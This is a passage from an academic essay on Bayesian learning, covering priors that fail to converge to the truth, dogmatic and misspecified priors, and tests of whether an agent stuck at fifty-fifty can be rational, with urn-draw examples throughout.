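In the main example, the agent sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. No finite string of digits settles this, since any string can continue periodically or non-periodically. A prior is open-minded if, whatever the agent has seen, some further digits would lead it to give "periodic" a probability of at least one half and others would lead it to give less. We can then build a sequence on which the agent keeps changing its mind, by adding digits that raise the probability to at least one half, then digits that lower it below one half, and so on forever. Belot proves that such sequences are typical in the topological sense for an open-minded agent, because all the others form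 a meagre set. Priors that are not open-minded also fail on infinitely many sequences.

Belot objects that a Bayesian must give its own failures probability zero. The failures themselves are not peculiar to Bayesians, since any other method of guessing from finite data has similar ones. But someone might reasonably choose a prior as the best available for a hard problem and still think there is some chance that it will never lead to the truth, and no prior permits both attitudes. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) extends the objection to forecasting. A Bayesian weather forecaster is certain that its probabilities of snow will match the observed frequencies in the long run, although every such forecaster fails on topologically typical sequences. Belot grants that this poses no special problem for a pragmatic statistician, because calibration in this sense is remote from practical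 questions.

The replies to *Bayesian Orgulity* that Belot lists challenge different parts of its argument. Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Stern (2018) reject the topological standard of modesty because it would require extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. Any finite string of zeros and ones can be followed by enough ones to bring the frequency of ones close to 1, then by enough zeros to bring it close to 0, and so on. Topologically typical sequences therefore have no limiting frequency. An agent who gave these sequences high probability would have to be nearly sure that frequencies never settle, which doesn't seem modest. This seems a strong reply to the claim that failure is "typical" in any sense that should worry the agent, though it doesn't remove the agent's certainty of success. *Pride and Probability* (2024) keeps the topological standard and finds that success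 is typical by that standard for several natural classes of problem, but not for all.

Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that the worry largely disappears if we think of convergence as learning from a large but finite number of observations. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger 2022) concedes more to Belot. It accepts that standard probability theory cannot properly express the idea that some hypotheses may stay out of reach of any finite investigation, and proposes a nonstandard theory instead. Weatherson's 2015 reply defends the claim in its title, *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*. Like Zimper's model, it drops the assumption that an agent's uncertainty must take the form of a single additive probability.

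Adam Elga's 2016 reply concerns countable additivity, which extends additivity to infinite sequences of events and is not implied by Savage's axioms. The usual convergence theorems need it, but a Bayesian may deny that rationality requires it. Without it, an agent can consistently give positive probability to its own failure to converge to the truth in the long run. Nielsen and Stewart developed this reply in 2019. In *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) refute a published characterisation of when a strong form of convergence holds under finite additivity. They also prove that this form holds for uncountably many agents whose probabilities are not countably additive.

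Elga's point bears on Zimper's argument, because Doob's theorem does not cover an agent who satisfies only Savage's axioms. For the urn, however, the bound exp(−nδ)/Π(N) uses only finite additivity, provided that the agent gives any finite series of draws the probability that the likelihood formula implies. The agent's estimate therefore still approaches the true share of blue balls if no interval around that share has prior probability zero.

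### From the agent's expectation to an observer's prediction

Belot counts estimating the bias of a coin among the easy problems, where typical Bayesian agents are practically guaranteed to find the truth, whatever it is. An agent whose prior has full support is certain that it will find the true share in the urn, and an observer would agree. An agent who is certain that θ is one half is just as confident of finding the true share, and Doob's theorem describes both agents' confidence equally well. To predict what either agent will report, an observer needs to know whether the true share is in the support of the agent's prior and whether the agent is right about how the draws arise.

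Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, explain consistency by imagining an oracle who knows the true parameter and checks whether the agent's beliefs approach it. Anyone who has counted the balls is in the oracle's position. Diaconis and Freedman give an equivalent condition that needs no oracle, which suits a Bayesian like Savage, who does not believe in objective chances. Under mild conditions, an agent's prior is consistent at every parameter value if and only if any other Bayesian, with any prior, is sure that their forecasts of future draws will come to agree with the agent's.

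An observer with a uniform prior is sure that any agent with full support will come to share the observer's forecasts. The observer is also sure that an agent who is certain that θ is one half will not, because the uniform prior gives probability zero to θ being exactly one half. That dogmatic agent, however, is sure that the observer's forecasts will converge to one half.

Diaconis and Freedman also recommend testing a prior before adopting it, using what they call the "what if" method. The agent makes up some data, works out the posterior, and asks whether it would accept that opinion after seeing such data. An agent inclined to be certain of one half could imagine 600 blues in 1,000 draws, or 600,000 in a million. If it would then want to move towards 0.6, it should not adopt a prior that makes this impossible.

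## Priors that exclude the truth or are slow to leave one half

Savage's axioms allow an agent to adopt a prior that makes learning impossible. The simplest example is a dogmatic prior, which puts all its probability on one value of θ. If that value is one half and the agent sees 600 or more blues in 1,000 draws, it concludes that it has seen a remarkable coincidence, since an urn that is half blue would yield that many about once in seven billion attempts. The agent reaches this conclusion without overlooking the data or breaking a rule.

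Zimper's Observation 4 assumes that the prior has full support, which excludes this agent. How much the argument weakens without that assumption depends on which other expected-utility agents would stay at one half.

### What one draw reveals

If an agent believes that draws are independent with a fixed chance θ of blue, then under squared loss, drawing a blue ball raises its estimate of θ by the prior variance of θ divided by the old estimate. The agent can therefore report exactly one half before and after the draw only if its prior is dogmatic, with all its probability on θ = 1/2.

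The proof for other losses is almost as short. Let the loss be a differentiable, symmetric and strictly convex function of the error x − θ, and let s be its slope. Then s increases with the error, is zero when the error is zero, and has the sign of the error otherwise. If one half is the best report before the draw, E[s(1/2 − θ)] = 0. A blue ball multiplies the prior probability of each value of θ by θ itself, so if one half is still the best report afterwards, E[θ s(1/2 − θ)] = 0. Subtracting half of the first equation from the second gives

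E[(θ − 1/2) s(1/2 − θ)] = 0.

Whenever θ differs from one half, the two factors have opposite signs, so their product is negative. The average can be zero only if θ equals one half with probability one. The argument uses no limit theorem and holds whatever share of the urn is really blue.

It also covers an agent who starts with a different estimate and settles on one half at some finite sample size. From that point on, the agent's posterior must be dogmatic. Any value of θ strictly between 0 and 1 gives every finite series of draws a positive probability, so no such series can eliminate a value that the prior allowed. The prior must therefore have been dogmatic too, and an expected-utility agent of this kind who ever settles on exactly one half must have reported one half from the start.

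One can state the result without mentioning θ, which suits anyone who shares Savage's doubts about hidden chances. O'Neill (2009), in *Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes' Effect*, shows that if each draw is scored 1 for blue and 0 otherwise, then for someone who regards the order of the draws as irrelevant, the covariance between any two of them equals the variance of θ. The covariance is zero only if the agent treats the draws as unrelated. An agent who forecasts one half after every possible series therefore treats the urn like a coin it knows to be fair. No other prior over θ fits these forecasts, because the prior in de Finetti's theorem is unique (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *De Finetti theorem*).

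Strict convexity of the loss is essential. An agent that minimises expected absolute error reports the posterior median. Suppose it starts 90 percent sure that θ is exactly one half and spreads the other 10 percent evenly over all values. If 60 percent of the draws are blue, the median stays at one half for about 235 draws, because until then the agent gives values above one half a probability of less than 50 percent. This agent is not dogmatic, and its report will eventually approach 0.6. Zimper's assumption of strictly concave utility excludes this loss.

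### When the prior rules out the true share

An agent's prior can be much less extreme than a dogmatic one and still lead to a report that rounds to one half. Suppose an agent thinks that an urn is either 50 percent or 90 percent blue, with equal probability. Under squared loss, its first report is 0.7. If the urn is actually 60 percent blue, the agent reports 0.521 after 10 draws with 6 blues, and 0.501 after 20 draws with 12 blues. The estimate has fallen below the true value of 0.6 and is approaching one half.

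Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, shows that as the sample grows, the posterior of an agent whose prior excludes the truth becomes confined to a set of parameter values that depends on the model, the support of the prior and the actual distribution of the data. When the support is finite, as in the version of the theorem in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, the set consists of the values in the support with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

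For the urn, this divergence is K, which governs how fast the likelihood shrinks. If the true share is 0.6, the divergence is 0.020 for the value 0.5 and 0.311 for the value 0.9, so the odds in favour of 0.5 grow roughly like exp(0.291n). After 30 blues in 50 draws, they are about two million to one. If the true share is 0.8, the divergences are 0.193 for 0.5 and 0.044 for 0.9, and the agent becomes certain of 0.9 instead.

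The value with the smaller divergence is not always the one numerically closer to the true share. If the true share is 0.72, the agent ends up at 0.5, although 0.9 is closer. Other colours are rare in an urn that is 90 percent blue, so each one drawn counts heavily against 0.9. The agent therefore switches from 0.5 to 0.9 at a true share of about 0.732, rather than at the midpoint of 0.7.

The posterior may never settle when two values are equally close to the truth in divergence, as Berk showed with an example. For an agent who allows only the shares 1/4 and 3/4, each blue ball triples the odds on 3/4 and each ball of another colour divides them by three. If the urn is exactly half blue, the surplus of blue balls over the others wanders ever further in both directions, so the estimate swings forever between values near 1/4 and values near 3/4. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2023), in *Pathwise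 concentration bounds for Bayesian beliefs*, use the same prior with outcomes that alternate strictly. After every odd-numbered outcome the data fit 3/4 slightly better, but the odds on 3/4 are only 3 to 1, however long the series. They also show that beliefs concentrate on the closest values exponentially fast when the number of possible outcomes is finite and the prior gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of each value in its support. An agent whose prior rules out the truth can thus become certain of the wrong share about as quickly as others become certain of the right one.

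Bayesian updating does not show the agent that the prior excludes the truth. After 600 blues in 1,000 draws, the agent who allowed only 0.5 and 0.9 is practically certain of 0.5, although an urn that is half blue would hardly ever produce such data. Bayes' rule only compares the values in the prior's support with each other, and the data are far more probable under 0.5 than under 0.9. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* describes an agent who is certain that a signal appears with frequency q in one state and 1 − q in the other, where q is between one half and one. If the signal appears every time, the agent becomes ever more confident of the first state but still expects a frequency of q.

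A prior that excludes the truth need not look eccentric. Someone might believe that no colour fills more than half of the urn but rule out no other composition. If the urn is 60 percent blue, 25 percent red and 15 percent green, this agent's estimates approach 50, 31.25 and 18.75 percent, so only the judgment about blue approaches fifty-fifty. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) calls this limit the information projection of the truth onto the support, which is the allowed composition with the smallest divergence from the truth.

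Several kinds of expected-utility agent have estimates that approach one half for a particular urn, but very few have estimates that do so for every urn. If the prior's support contains some other value, the estimate will approach that value whenever it is the true share. An agent who rounds to the nearest 5 percent will answer 50 percent in the long run for every urn only if she is certain that the blue share lies between 47.5 and 52.5 percent. A researcher who watches a respondent learn about one urn cannot distinguish this near-dogmatism from the milder mistake of overlooking a share of 0.6, but could do so by giving the same respondent a second urn with 90 percent blue balls.

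### Full support and slow learning

Requiring full support removes all these agents, but it says nothing about how soon the others learn. Take the prior Beta(5000, 5000), which gives positive probability to every interval between 0 and 1. If 60 percent of n draws are blue, the estimate exceeds one half by

0.1n/(10,000 + n).

This reaches 0.025 at about 3,333 draws. Until then, an agent who rounds its report to the nearest 5 percent, as survey respondents often do, answers 50 percent. It then answers 55 percent until about 30,000 draws, and 60 percent after that. Such an agent satisfies every condition of Observation 4.

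The answer changes sooner with other symmetric Beta priors, in proportion to the number of imaginary draws in the prior. The table assumes that 60 percent of the draws are blue throughout.

| Prior | Central 95 percent of the prior | Draws before a report to the nearest 1 percent leaves 50 | Nearest 5 percent | Nearest 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(100, 100) | 0.43 to 0.57 | about 11 | about 67 | about 200 |
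| Beta(1000, 1000) | 0.48 to 0.52 | about 105 | about 667 | about 2,000 |
| Beta(5000, 5000) | 0.49 to 0.51 | about 526 | about 3,333 | about 10,000 |

For any finite sample, some prior with full support keeps the rounded answer at 50 percent whatever the draws. Under Beta(10000, 10000), even 1,000 blue balls in a row raise the estimate only to 0.524. The bounds in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* therefore cover only agents whose priors all put at least a common minimum weight on every reasonable part of the parameter space. Fudenberg and colleagues make a similar point about parameters without an upper limit. If the prior probability near the best-fitting values can be arbitrarily low, no fixed number of observations outweighs every prior.

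The agent's confidence in one half only partly explains why it learns slowly under Beta(5000, 5000). It also considers large departures from one half very improbable, and gives blue shares above 0.59 a total probability of less than 10⁻⁷². The Beta prior is in one sense less committed to one half than the prior of an agent who is 99 percent sure that θ is exactly one half and spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly, because the Beta prior gives no single value positive probability. But with 60 percent blue draws, the second agent's estimate passes 0.525 after about 300 draws, more than ten times sooner than under the Beta prior.

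For coins, a fairly concentrated prior is reasonable. O'Neill discusses the Belgian euro, which two statisticians spun 250 times, getting 140 heads. A conventional test for bias gives a p-value of 0.0664, which many researchers would treat as no evidence against fairness. O'Neill finds it unsatisfactory either to assume that the coin is exactly fair, which ignores a real possibility of bias, or to estimate its chance of heads at 0.56, which ignores what we know about other coins. A uniform prior gives an estimate of 0.560, Beta(100, 100) gives 0.533 and Beta(5000, 5000) gives 0.501. The middle estimate seems sensible given long experience with coins, but an agent who knows nothing about the balls in an urn has no such experience.

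Beta(100, 100) is a more serious difficulty for the argument than Beta(5000, 5000), which is so extreme that overcoming it takes thousands of draws. An agent with the Beta(100, 100) prior thinks only that the chance is probably between 43 and 57 percent. After fifty relevant observations, 60 percent of them successes, the agent would still answer 50 percent when rounding to the nearest 5. Few survey respondents have even fifty independent observations that bear directly on their own chance of living to seventy-five. Because their samples are small, answers of 50 percent can be consistent with full support and ordinary Bayesian learning.

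### Three colours and one prior

All these agents answer questions about blue only. Once red and green are included, no single prior fits the ignorant agent's three reports of one half, because they add up to 1.5. Under squared loss, their total expected loss is at least 3 × (1/6)² = 1/12 higher than that of the best reports. This holds for every prior, including the dogmatic ones, even before the first draw.

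With any other differentiable, symmetric and strictly convex loss, two colours are enough. Let b and r be the blue and red shares, and s the slope of the loss. If one half is the best report for both, then

E[s(1/2 − b) + s(1/2 − r)] = 0.

The two errors, 1/2 − b and 1/2 − r, add up to the green share, which the agent knows is positive. So if one error is negative, the other is positive and larger in size. Because the loss is symmetric and its slope increases, the sum of its slopes at the two errors is positive for every possible composition, and the average of that sum cannot be zero.

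Absolute error again gives a different result. An agent who thinks that either blue or red fills most of the urn, with equal probability, can report one half for both without increasing its expected error. Adding green brings back the contradiction. For one half to be a median for all three colours, each would have to fill at least half of the urn with probability at least one half. Since no two colours can do this at once, the three probabilities would add up to at least 1.5, but they can't exceed 1.

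The argument can also be made using only choices among bets. Suppose the agent is indifferent between betting on blue and betting on not blue. A bet on not blue wins on red or green, so it is better than a bet on red alone. The agent therefore prefers blue to red. But if it is also indifferent between red and not red, the same reasoning shows that it prefers red to blue. To avoid this contradiction while ranking bets consistently, the agent must not care about having green as an extra winning colour, but an expected-utility agent who gives green a positive probability always does.

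In Zimper's formal model, additivity does not rule out the ignorant agent, because each colour has its own state space. Three separate dogmatic priors, one for each colour, reproduce the agent's reports forever, and only the assumption of full support rules them out.

Savage's theory does not allow this patchwork, since it applies one probability measure to all the states. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) likewise describes the economist's version of Bayesianism as requiring a single measure on a state space that resolves all relevant uncertainty. If we hold the agent to that standard, the colours alone show that it is not an expected-utility maximiser reporting its expectations. We need no assumption about the support of its prior, how the draws arise or how many the agent sees.

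One colour is enough to distinguish the two agents if we also ask about more than one draw. Two draws can come out in four ways: both blue, only the first blue, only the second blue, or neither. An agent who gives every uncertain event probability one half gives one half to each, for a total of 2. The dogmatic expected-utility agent gives each one quarter, so it imitates the ignorant agent only when every question is about a single draw.

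The additivity argument applies to survey respondents only if the survey asks about enough events. A person who answers one question, about living to seventy-five, gives one number, and any number between 0 and 1 is consistent with an additive probability. Asking for the probabilities of dying before seventy, between seventy and eighty, and after eighty would allow a test of additivity without any data on how the respondent learns. With a single question, the argument against expected utility has to rely on learning, and so needs an assumption about the prior.

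### Is certainty of one half a form of ignorance?

It would be strange for an agent with no information about the urn to be certain that exactly half of the balls are blue. In Zimper's example the agent knows the total number of balls, so it may even know that this is impossible. If there are 1,001 balls, the blue share must be a multiple of 1/1,001, and none of these multiples equals one half. Fudenberg and colleagues mention urns of known size as a case where reasonable priors have finite support. Such a prior leaves gaps between the possible shares, so it literally lacks full support, but an agent who gives every possible share some probability will still learn the true one.

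Gilboa and colleagues use two coins to show that "fifty-fifty" can mean different things. You have tossed the first coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads. A stranger hands you the second, and you know nothing about it. You would probably say the chance of heads is one half for both, but only the first estimate is based on evidence. Gilboa and colleagues object that the Bayesian approach cannot express this difference.

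A prior over θ expresses part of it. If you began with a uniform prior, your belief about the familiar coin is now Beta(501, 501), while your belief about the stranger's coin is still Beta(1, 1). If each coin then lands heads 600 times in 1,000 further tosses, your estimate becomes 0.550 for the familiar coin and 0.600 for the stranger's. Someone with a dogmatic prior stays at 0.500, as if the earlier record had been infinitely long. Judged by how little new evidence changes the estimate, the dogmatic agent is as far from ignorance as possible. Gilboa and colleagues can reply that the uniform prior for the stranger's coin is itself a precise opinion that no evidence supports, and that enlarging the state space to include the amount of evidence only raises the same problem for a larger prior.

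They would not accept one half as a well-behaved ignorant person's answer anyway. They argue that a Martian who knows nothing about wars on Earth has no good reason to give war a probability of 50 percent. Equal probabilities need some support, such as the physical symmetry of a coin or a roulette wheel. Without it, they think it more rational to admit having no probability than to make one up. On this view, an agent with either the uniform or the dogmatic prior assumes more than it knows, though it assumes far more with the dogmatic one.

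Their example of a dogmatic believer is a graduate student who gives probability one to being among the best economists in the world. After failing the preliminary exams, the student applies Bayes' rule and concludes that the professors are not clever enough to recognise the student's talent. The student may satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still, in their words, need to be "treated as delusional". The agent who attributes 600 blues in 1,000 draws to coincidence is in much the same position.

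Zimper might reasonably answer that "ignorant" only names a pattern of reports and implies nothing about how much the agent feels it knows. Under this definition, a dogmatic prior does produce an ignorant agent, at least for questions about a single colour and a single draw. But such a prior is an unattractive explanation of why people say "fifty-fifty", because it attributes extreme knowledge to people who seem to be expressing a lack of it.

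The two explanations predict different responses to a bet that the blue share lies between 40 and 60 percent. Someone certain that θ is one half should be willing to take the bet at any odds, but someone who says "fifty-fifty" for want of a better answer should refuse it if the odds are poor enough.

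## Bayesians who cannot learn from the data they see

An agent with an unusual view of how the data arise can be uncertain about θ, rule out no value of it, and still report exactly one half after any amount of data. Only an agent who takes the draws to be independent trials with chance θ of blue must be certain that θ is one half to keep giving that answer.

### A clerk who may have the labels swapped

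Suppose the agent cannot see the balls. A clerk draws from the urn with replacement and calls out "blue" or "not blue". The agent thinks the clerk is equally likely to report every draw correctly or to swap the two labels every time. Its prior on θ is uniform in both cases.

If k of n reports are "blue", the likelihood of θ is

½ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) + ½ θ^(n − k) (1 − θ)^k.

Replacing θ by 1 − θ swaps the two terms and leaves their sum unchanged, so the likelihood is symmetric about one half. The uniform prior is symmetric too, so the posterior is also symmetric and its mean is one half for every k and n.

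One half is also the best report under any other symmetric, strictly convex loss. Let L(x) be the expected loss of reporting x. Because the posterior and the loss are both symmetric, L(x) = L(1 − x). One half is the midpoint between x and 1 − x, so strict convexity gives

L(½) < ½ L(x) + ½ L(1 − x) = L(x)

for every x other than one half.

After 600 reports of "blue" in 1,000, the posterior has two equal peaks, near 0.4 and 0.6. The agent is almost certain that its estimate of one half is wrong by about 0.1. But an estimate of 0.6 would risk an error of 0.2 and, because squared loss is convex, would double the expected loss from about 0.010 to 0.020. If the agent instead won a prize for coming within 0.05 of θ, it would choose about 0.4 or about 0.6, since one half would almost certainly miss.

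The clerk's listener and the dogmatic agent respond differently to a bet that the blue share lies between 40 and 60 percent. After 900 reports of "blue" in 1,000, the dogmatic agent still takes the bet at any odds, while the listener refuses it at almost any odds because it is nearly sure that the share is close to either 90 or 10 percent.

### Why more reports do not help

The listener's prior has full support, but the identification condition of Doob's theorem fails. The unknown is now a pair, θ and the clerk's labelling, and identification requires different pairs to give the reports different distributions. A 60 percent blue urn with correct labels and a 40 percent blue urn with swapped labels both produce "blue" reports with probability 0.6, so no sample of reports can distinguish them.

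The chance φ that a report is "blue" is either θ or 1 − θ. The reports identify φ, and the agent learns it. After 600 "blue" reports in 1,000, its estimate of φ is 0.600. Its estimate of θ also converges, but to the expectation of θ given the infinite sequence of reports. That expectation is one half because the sequence determines only φ, and θ is equally likely to be φ or 1 − φ.

If we instead treat θ as the only parameter, the condition that fails is independence. Even an agent who knew that θ was 0.6 would learn about the labels from the first report, and after one "blue" it would raise its probability of "blue" on the next report from 0.50 to 0.52.

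The estimate stays at exactly one half only because the agent's doubt is perfectly even. Let q be its probability that the labels are correct. Under a uniform prior on θ, any series of reports is equally probable with either labelling, so q never changes. If a fraction f of the reports are "blue" in the long run, the estimate approaches

½ + (2q − 1)(f − ½).

With f = 0.6, this is 0.52 when q is 0.6 and 0.58 when q is 0.9. An agent who rounds to the nearest 5 percent would answer 50 percent forever if q were between 0.375 and 0.625, so q does not have to be exactly 0.5 for the agent to be approximately ignorant.

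The prior on θ must also be even. An agent who spreads probability evenly over all mixtures of blue, red and green starts with an estimate of one third for blue. Suppose it thinks the labels "blue" and "not blue" are as likely to be swapped as correct, and 60 percent of the reports are "blue". Its estimate then rises to 0.48, because under its prior a 40 percent blue urn is more likely than a 60 percent blue urn by three to two. If the agent instead thinks the clerk is equally likely to have used any arrangement of the three colour names, its estimates stay at one third each.

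### Irrelevant draws and changing urns

An agent can also stay at one half because it thinks the draws have no bearing on the question. Suppose it watches draws from one urn, is asked about another, and believes that the urns' contents are independent. The likelihood of the data is then the same for every θ, so the posterior equals the prior, and an agent whose prior mean is one half will always report one half. An agent whose prior mean is 0.3 would likewise stay at 0.3, so irrelevance doesn't explain why the estimate is one half in particular.

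Data that are only partly relevant have a similar effect. Let r be the agent's probability that the two urns are one urn, and let its priors be uniform. The draws do not change r. If 60 percent of them are blue, the estimate approaches 0.5 + 0.1r. When r is below one quarter, this rounds to 50 percent, to the nearest 5 percentage points. A survey respondent who hears how long some strangers lived could easily think those lifespans this weakly related to their own.

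Another agent believes that each draw comes from a newly filled urn, whose blue share is picked independently from a distribution symmetric about one half. There is no fixed θ to learn, and the agent can learn nothing about the next urn from past draws, so its best report for that urn's blue share is always one half. Like the dogmatic agent, it gives every series of n colours probability 2⁻ⁿ and finds 600 blues in 1,000 draws just as surprising, but it remains uncertain about the contents of the next urn.

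The chance may also change gradually. In *Learning the Ergodic Decomposition*, Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2013) describe an economy with a hidden state, good or bad, that persists from one period to the next with probability p. The agent observes only an outcome, which matches the hidden state with probability q. Suppose the agent knows that p and q are both 0.6. Each outcome is informative, but the information goes out of date so fast that the agent's forecast of a good outcome stays between 0.495 and 0.505, and so rounds to 50% in every period. If the economy works this way, nobody could forecast better from the outcomes alone.

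### When the agent observes the event itself

Unlike the clerk's listener, who never sees a ball, the agent who believes in changing urns sees every one, and this limits what an unusual view of the data can achieve. If an agent observes each outcome and, after every possible history, gives the next one probability one half, then multiplying these conditional probabilities gives every series of n outcomes probability 2⁻ⁿ. The agent therefore has the same beliefs about the outcomes as someone tossing a fair coin, whatever it believes about how the data arise. The derivation does not require the trials to be independent, or even to follow a stable pattern.

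The same beliefs can still be described in very different ways. Al-Najjar and Shmaya discuss an example by Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky in which the "parameter" is the entire infinite sequence of heads and tails, fixed in advance, with a uniform prior over all sequences. Because the tosses identify this parameter, the posterior converges to the true sequence, as Doob's theorem requires. Yet the agent always assigns probability one half to heads on the next toss. Learning a parameter therefore helps with prediction only if the parameter describes some lasting pattern.

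For stationary processes, whose probabilities do not depend on when one starts watching, Al-Najjar and Shmaya use as the parameter the long-run frequencies of all finite blocks of outcomes. Splitting up the agent's belief by this parameter is called the ergodic decomposition. For independent draws, the parameter reduces to θ. They prove that, in all but a vanishing share of periods, the agent's forecast of the next outcome becomes close to the forecast of someone who knew these frequencies. Like Doob's theorem, the result is guaranteed only for almost every parameter value under the agent's own prior. It implies that an agent with stationary beliefs whose forecasts stay close to one half must expect that even someone who knew all the long-run frequencies would nearly always give a forecast close to one half.

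The clerk's listener satisfies this theorem. After 600 "blue" reports in 1,000, it forecasts that the next report will be "blue" with probability 0.6. Only its forecast of the ball's actual colour, which it never observes, stays at one half.

In Zimper's urn the agent sees each ball, so it lacks the listener's reason for not learning unless it distrusts its own eyes. By contrast, a person asked about living to seventy-five has seen other people die or survive, but the event in question has not happened yet and will happen only once.

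### Doubt about what the signals mean

One-off questions of this kind are the subject of Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. In their simplest case there are two possible states, A and B, and a long series of signals, each a or b. Given the state, the signals are independent, but the observer is unsure how often a occurs in each state. Let f_A and f_B be the observer's densities for that frequency in the two states, and π_A and π_B the prior probabilities of the states. If both densities are positive everywhere and the observed frequency of a approaches ρ, the observer's probability of A approaches

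π_A f_A(ρ) / [π_A f_A(ρ) + π_B f_B(ρ)].

An endless series thus gives the observer the same information as a single observation of the number ρ, and it never makes the observer certain of the state. If the two densities are equal at ρ, the observer's belief returns to the prior.

In a slight variant of their example, an agent's probability for state A starts at one half, moves away, and then returns. The agent is 99 percent sure that each signal matches the state with probability 0.75. It gives the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that the signals are unrelated to the state and that a could occur with any frequency. In the data, 60 percent of the signals are a.

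| Number of signals | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.51 |

At first the surplus of a signals counts in favour of A. But 60 percent fits badly with both 75 and 25 percent, and in a large sample the agent concludes that the signals were never informative. This resembles Zimper's agent, who follows the data for a while before settling at one half, although here the probability only approaches one half. In a more familiar example from Acemoglu and colleagues, a university president hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work and learns that a candidate for promotion has three papers in it. Two more papers would strengthen the candidate's case, but 2,000 would make the president doubt that the journal is so selective.

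An agent expects to learn unless it has a lot of doubt about the signals. The agent in the table gave very little probability in advance to a frequency near 60 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that as doubt about the signals approaches zero, each observer becomes nearly certain that it will learn the state. The clerk's listener fits this pattern, since its estimate would reach 0.598 with only a 1 percent chance of swapped labels.

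Agreement between observers is much more fragile. In any model where both know how often each signal occurs, some arbitrarily small doubt about those frequencies would make each nearly certain that their beliefs will stay far apart. Suppose one is almost sure that signals match the state within a very narrow margin of 75 percent of the time, and the other is almost sure of a similarly narrow margin around 76 percent. Each expects a frequency that the other will consider uninformative, which will send the other back to the prior. If both priors are one half, each expects one of them to end near certainty and the other at fifty-fifty. In one family of cases where the doubt narrows around two such figures, agreement survives if the doubt has the thin tails of a normal distribution but not if it has the heavy tails of a Pareto distribution.

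These observers still agree about future signals, because they all learn ρ. But they fail to learn the state, which is usually what matters to them.

### Two kinds of fifty-fifty inside expected utility

In *A Bayesian model of Knightian uncertainty*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2015) argue that expected utility can express the difference between chances an agent knows and chances it does not. The economist Frank Knight used the word "uncertainty" only for unknown chances. In their model, the agent receives independent payments that depend on an unknown θ.

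An agent who knows that θ is one half and an agent with a uniform prior both value a single bet on blue at even odds. Halevy and Feltkamp showed in 2005 that the two agents differ when there are two draws. Suppose each blue ball pays one unit and the agent spends the total at the end. If the agent knows that θ is one half, the totals 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Under the uniform prior, each total has probability ⅓. The mean is the same but the spread is larger, so a risk-averse agent prefers the urn it knows. In a simulation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein in which the agent can also save, the agent with the uniform prior consumes less at first, as a precaution. These results partly answer the objection by Gilboa and colleagues that a Bayesian must treat a familiar coin and a stranger's coin alike.

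However, it does not produce a permanently ignorant agent. The payments are independent with a fixed θ, so the agent learns θ and its estimate moves away from one half. To stay ignorant, the agent would need something to keep renewing its doubt. Al-Najjar and Weinstein mention a "belief shock", in which the agent begins to question whether the parameter is stable and whether past data are relevant to it. If such a shock came after every payment and restored the original prior, the agent would behave like the one who expects a new urn for each draw.

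They also prove that data cannot show such uncertain beliefs to be right or wrong. Suppose two people both allow only θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6 but give the two values different weights. A fair test of the first person's belief should almost surely accept it if it is correct. Because that belief gives positive weight to both values, the test must almost surely accept it whether θ is 0.4 or 0.6. The test will therefore almost surely accept the first person's belief even if the second person's weights are correct. An observer with unlimited draws from one urn can find θ, but can't show that either person began with the wrong weights.

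### Can tests of updating catch an agent who stays at one half?

Even if we cannot fault someone's prior, we can ask whether their beliefs change consistently with Bayes' rule. Shmaya and Yariv give a condition for this in experiments where the researcher knows which signals a subject may receive. As Molavi describes it, the prior must lie in the convex hull of the posteriors, which for a single event means between the lowest and the highest. An agent who says one half before and after every signal meets this condition, because the prior equals every posterior.

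Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, propose a test of Bayesian updating that does not require knowing the signals. A person who gives an event probability π has uncertainty π(1 − π) about it, and their belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in π over time. For a Bayesian whose beliefs about the process are correct, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

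In their example, a person waits to see whether two fair coins both land heads. The initial belief is ¼ and the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the belief moves to ½ and then to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the belief drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 3/16 to 0.

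The ignorant agent passes this test perfectly. While it waits, its movement is zero and its uncertainty stays at ¼. Once it sees what happened, its belief jumps to 0 or 1, which adds ¼ to movement and removes ¼ of uncertainty. In a single step from π to π′, movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by

(2π − 1)(π − π′),

and this is zero whenever π is one half. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test would therefore miss even a set of beliefs that all moved from ½ to ¾, which no correct Bayesian would hold.

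When they applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement was 120 percent of the fall in uncertainty. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, used it on Americans' wage expectations and found that average movement was 518 percent of the average fall in uncertainty. On average, then, people in both studies revised their beliefs too much. These averages don't show how many people never revised at all, because someone who stays at one half adds nothing to movement or to the fall in uncertainty until the event is settled.

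A simpler test is whether the agent's final changes in belief tend to go in one direction. A correct Bayesian's belief should not change on average when it sees the ball. But if blue comes up 60 percent of the time, an agent who always says one half will raise its belief in blue by 0.1 on average. An agent who fails this test may simply be wrong about the process, which can happen even in a laboratory. Bland and Rosokha (2021) found that most of their subjects were best described as Bayesians, but there was strong evidence that subjects' initial beliefs did not match what the experimenters had told them about the process.

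### What would give the hypothesis content

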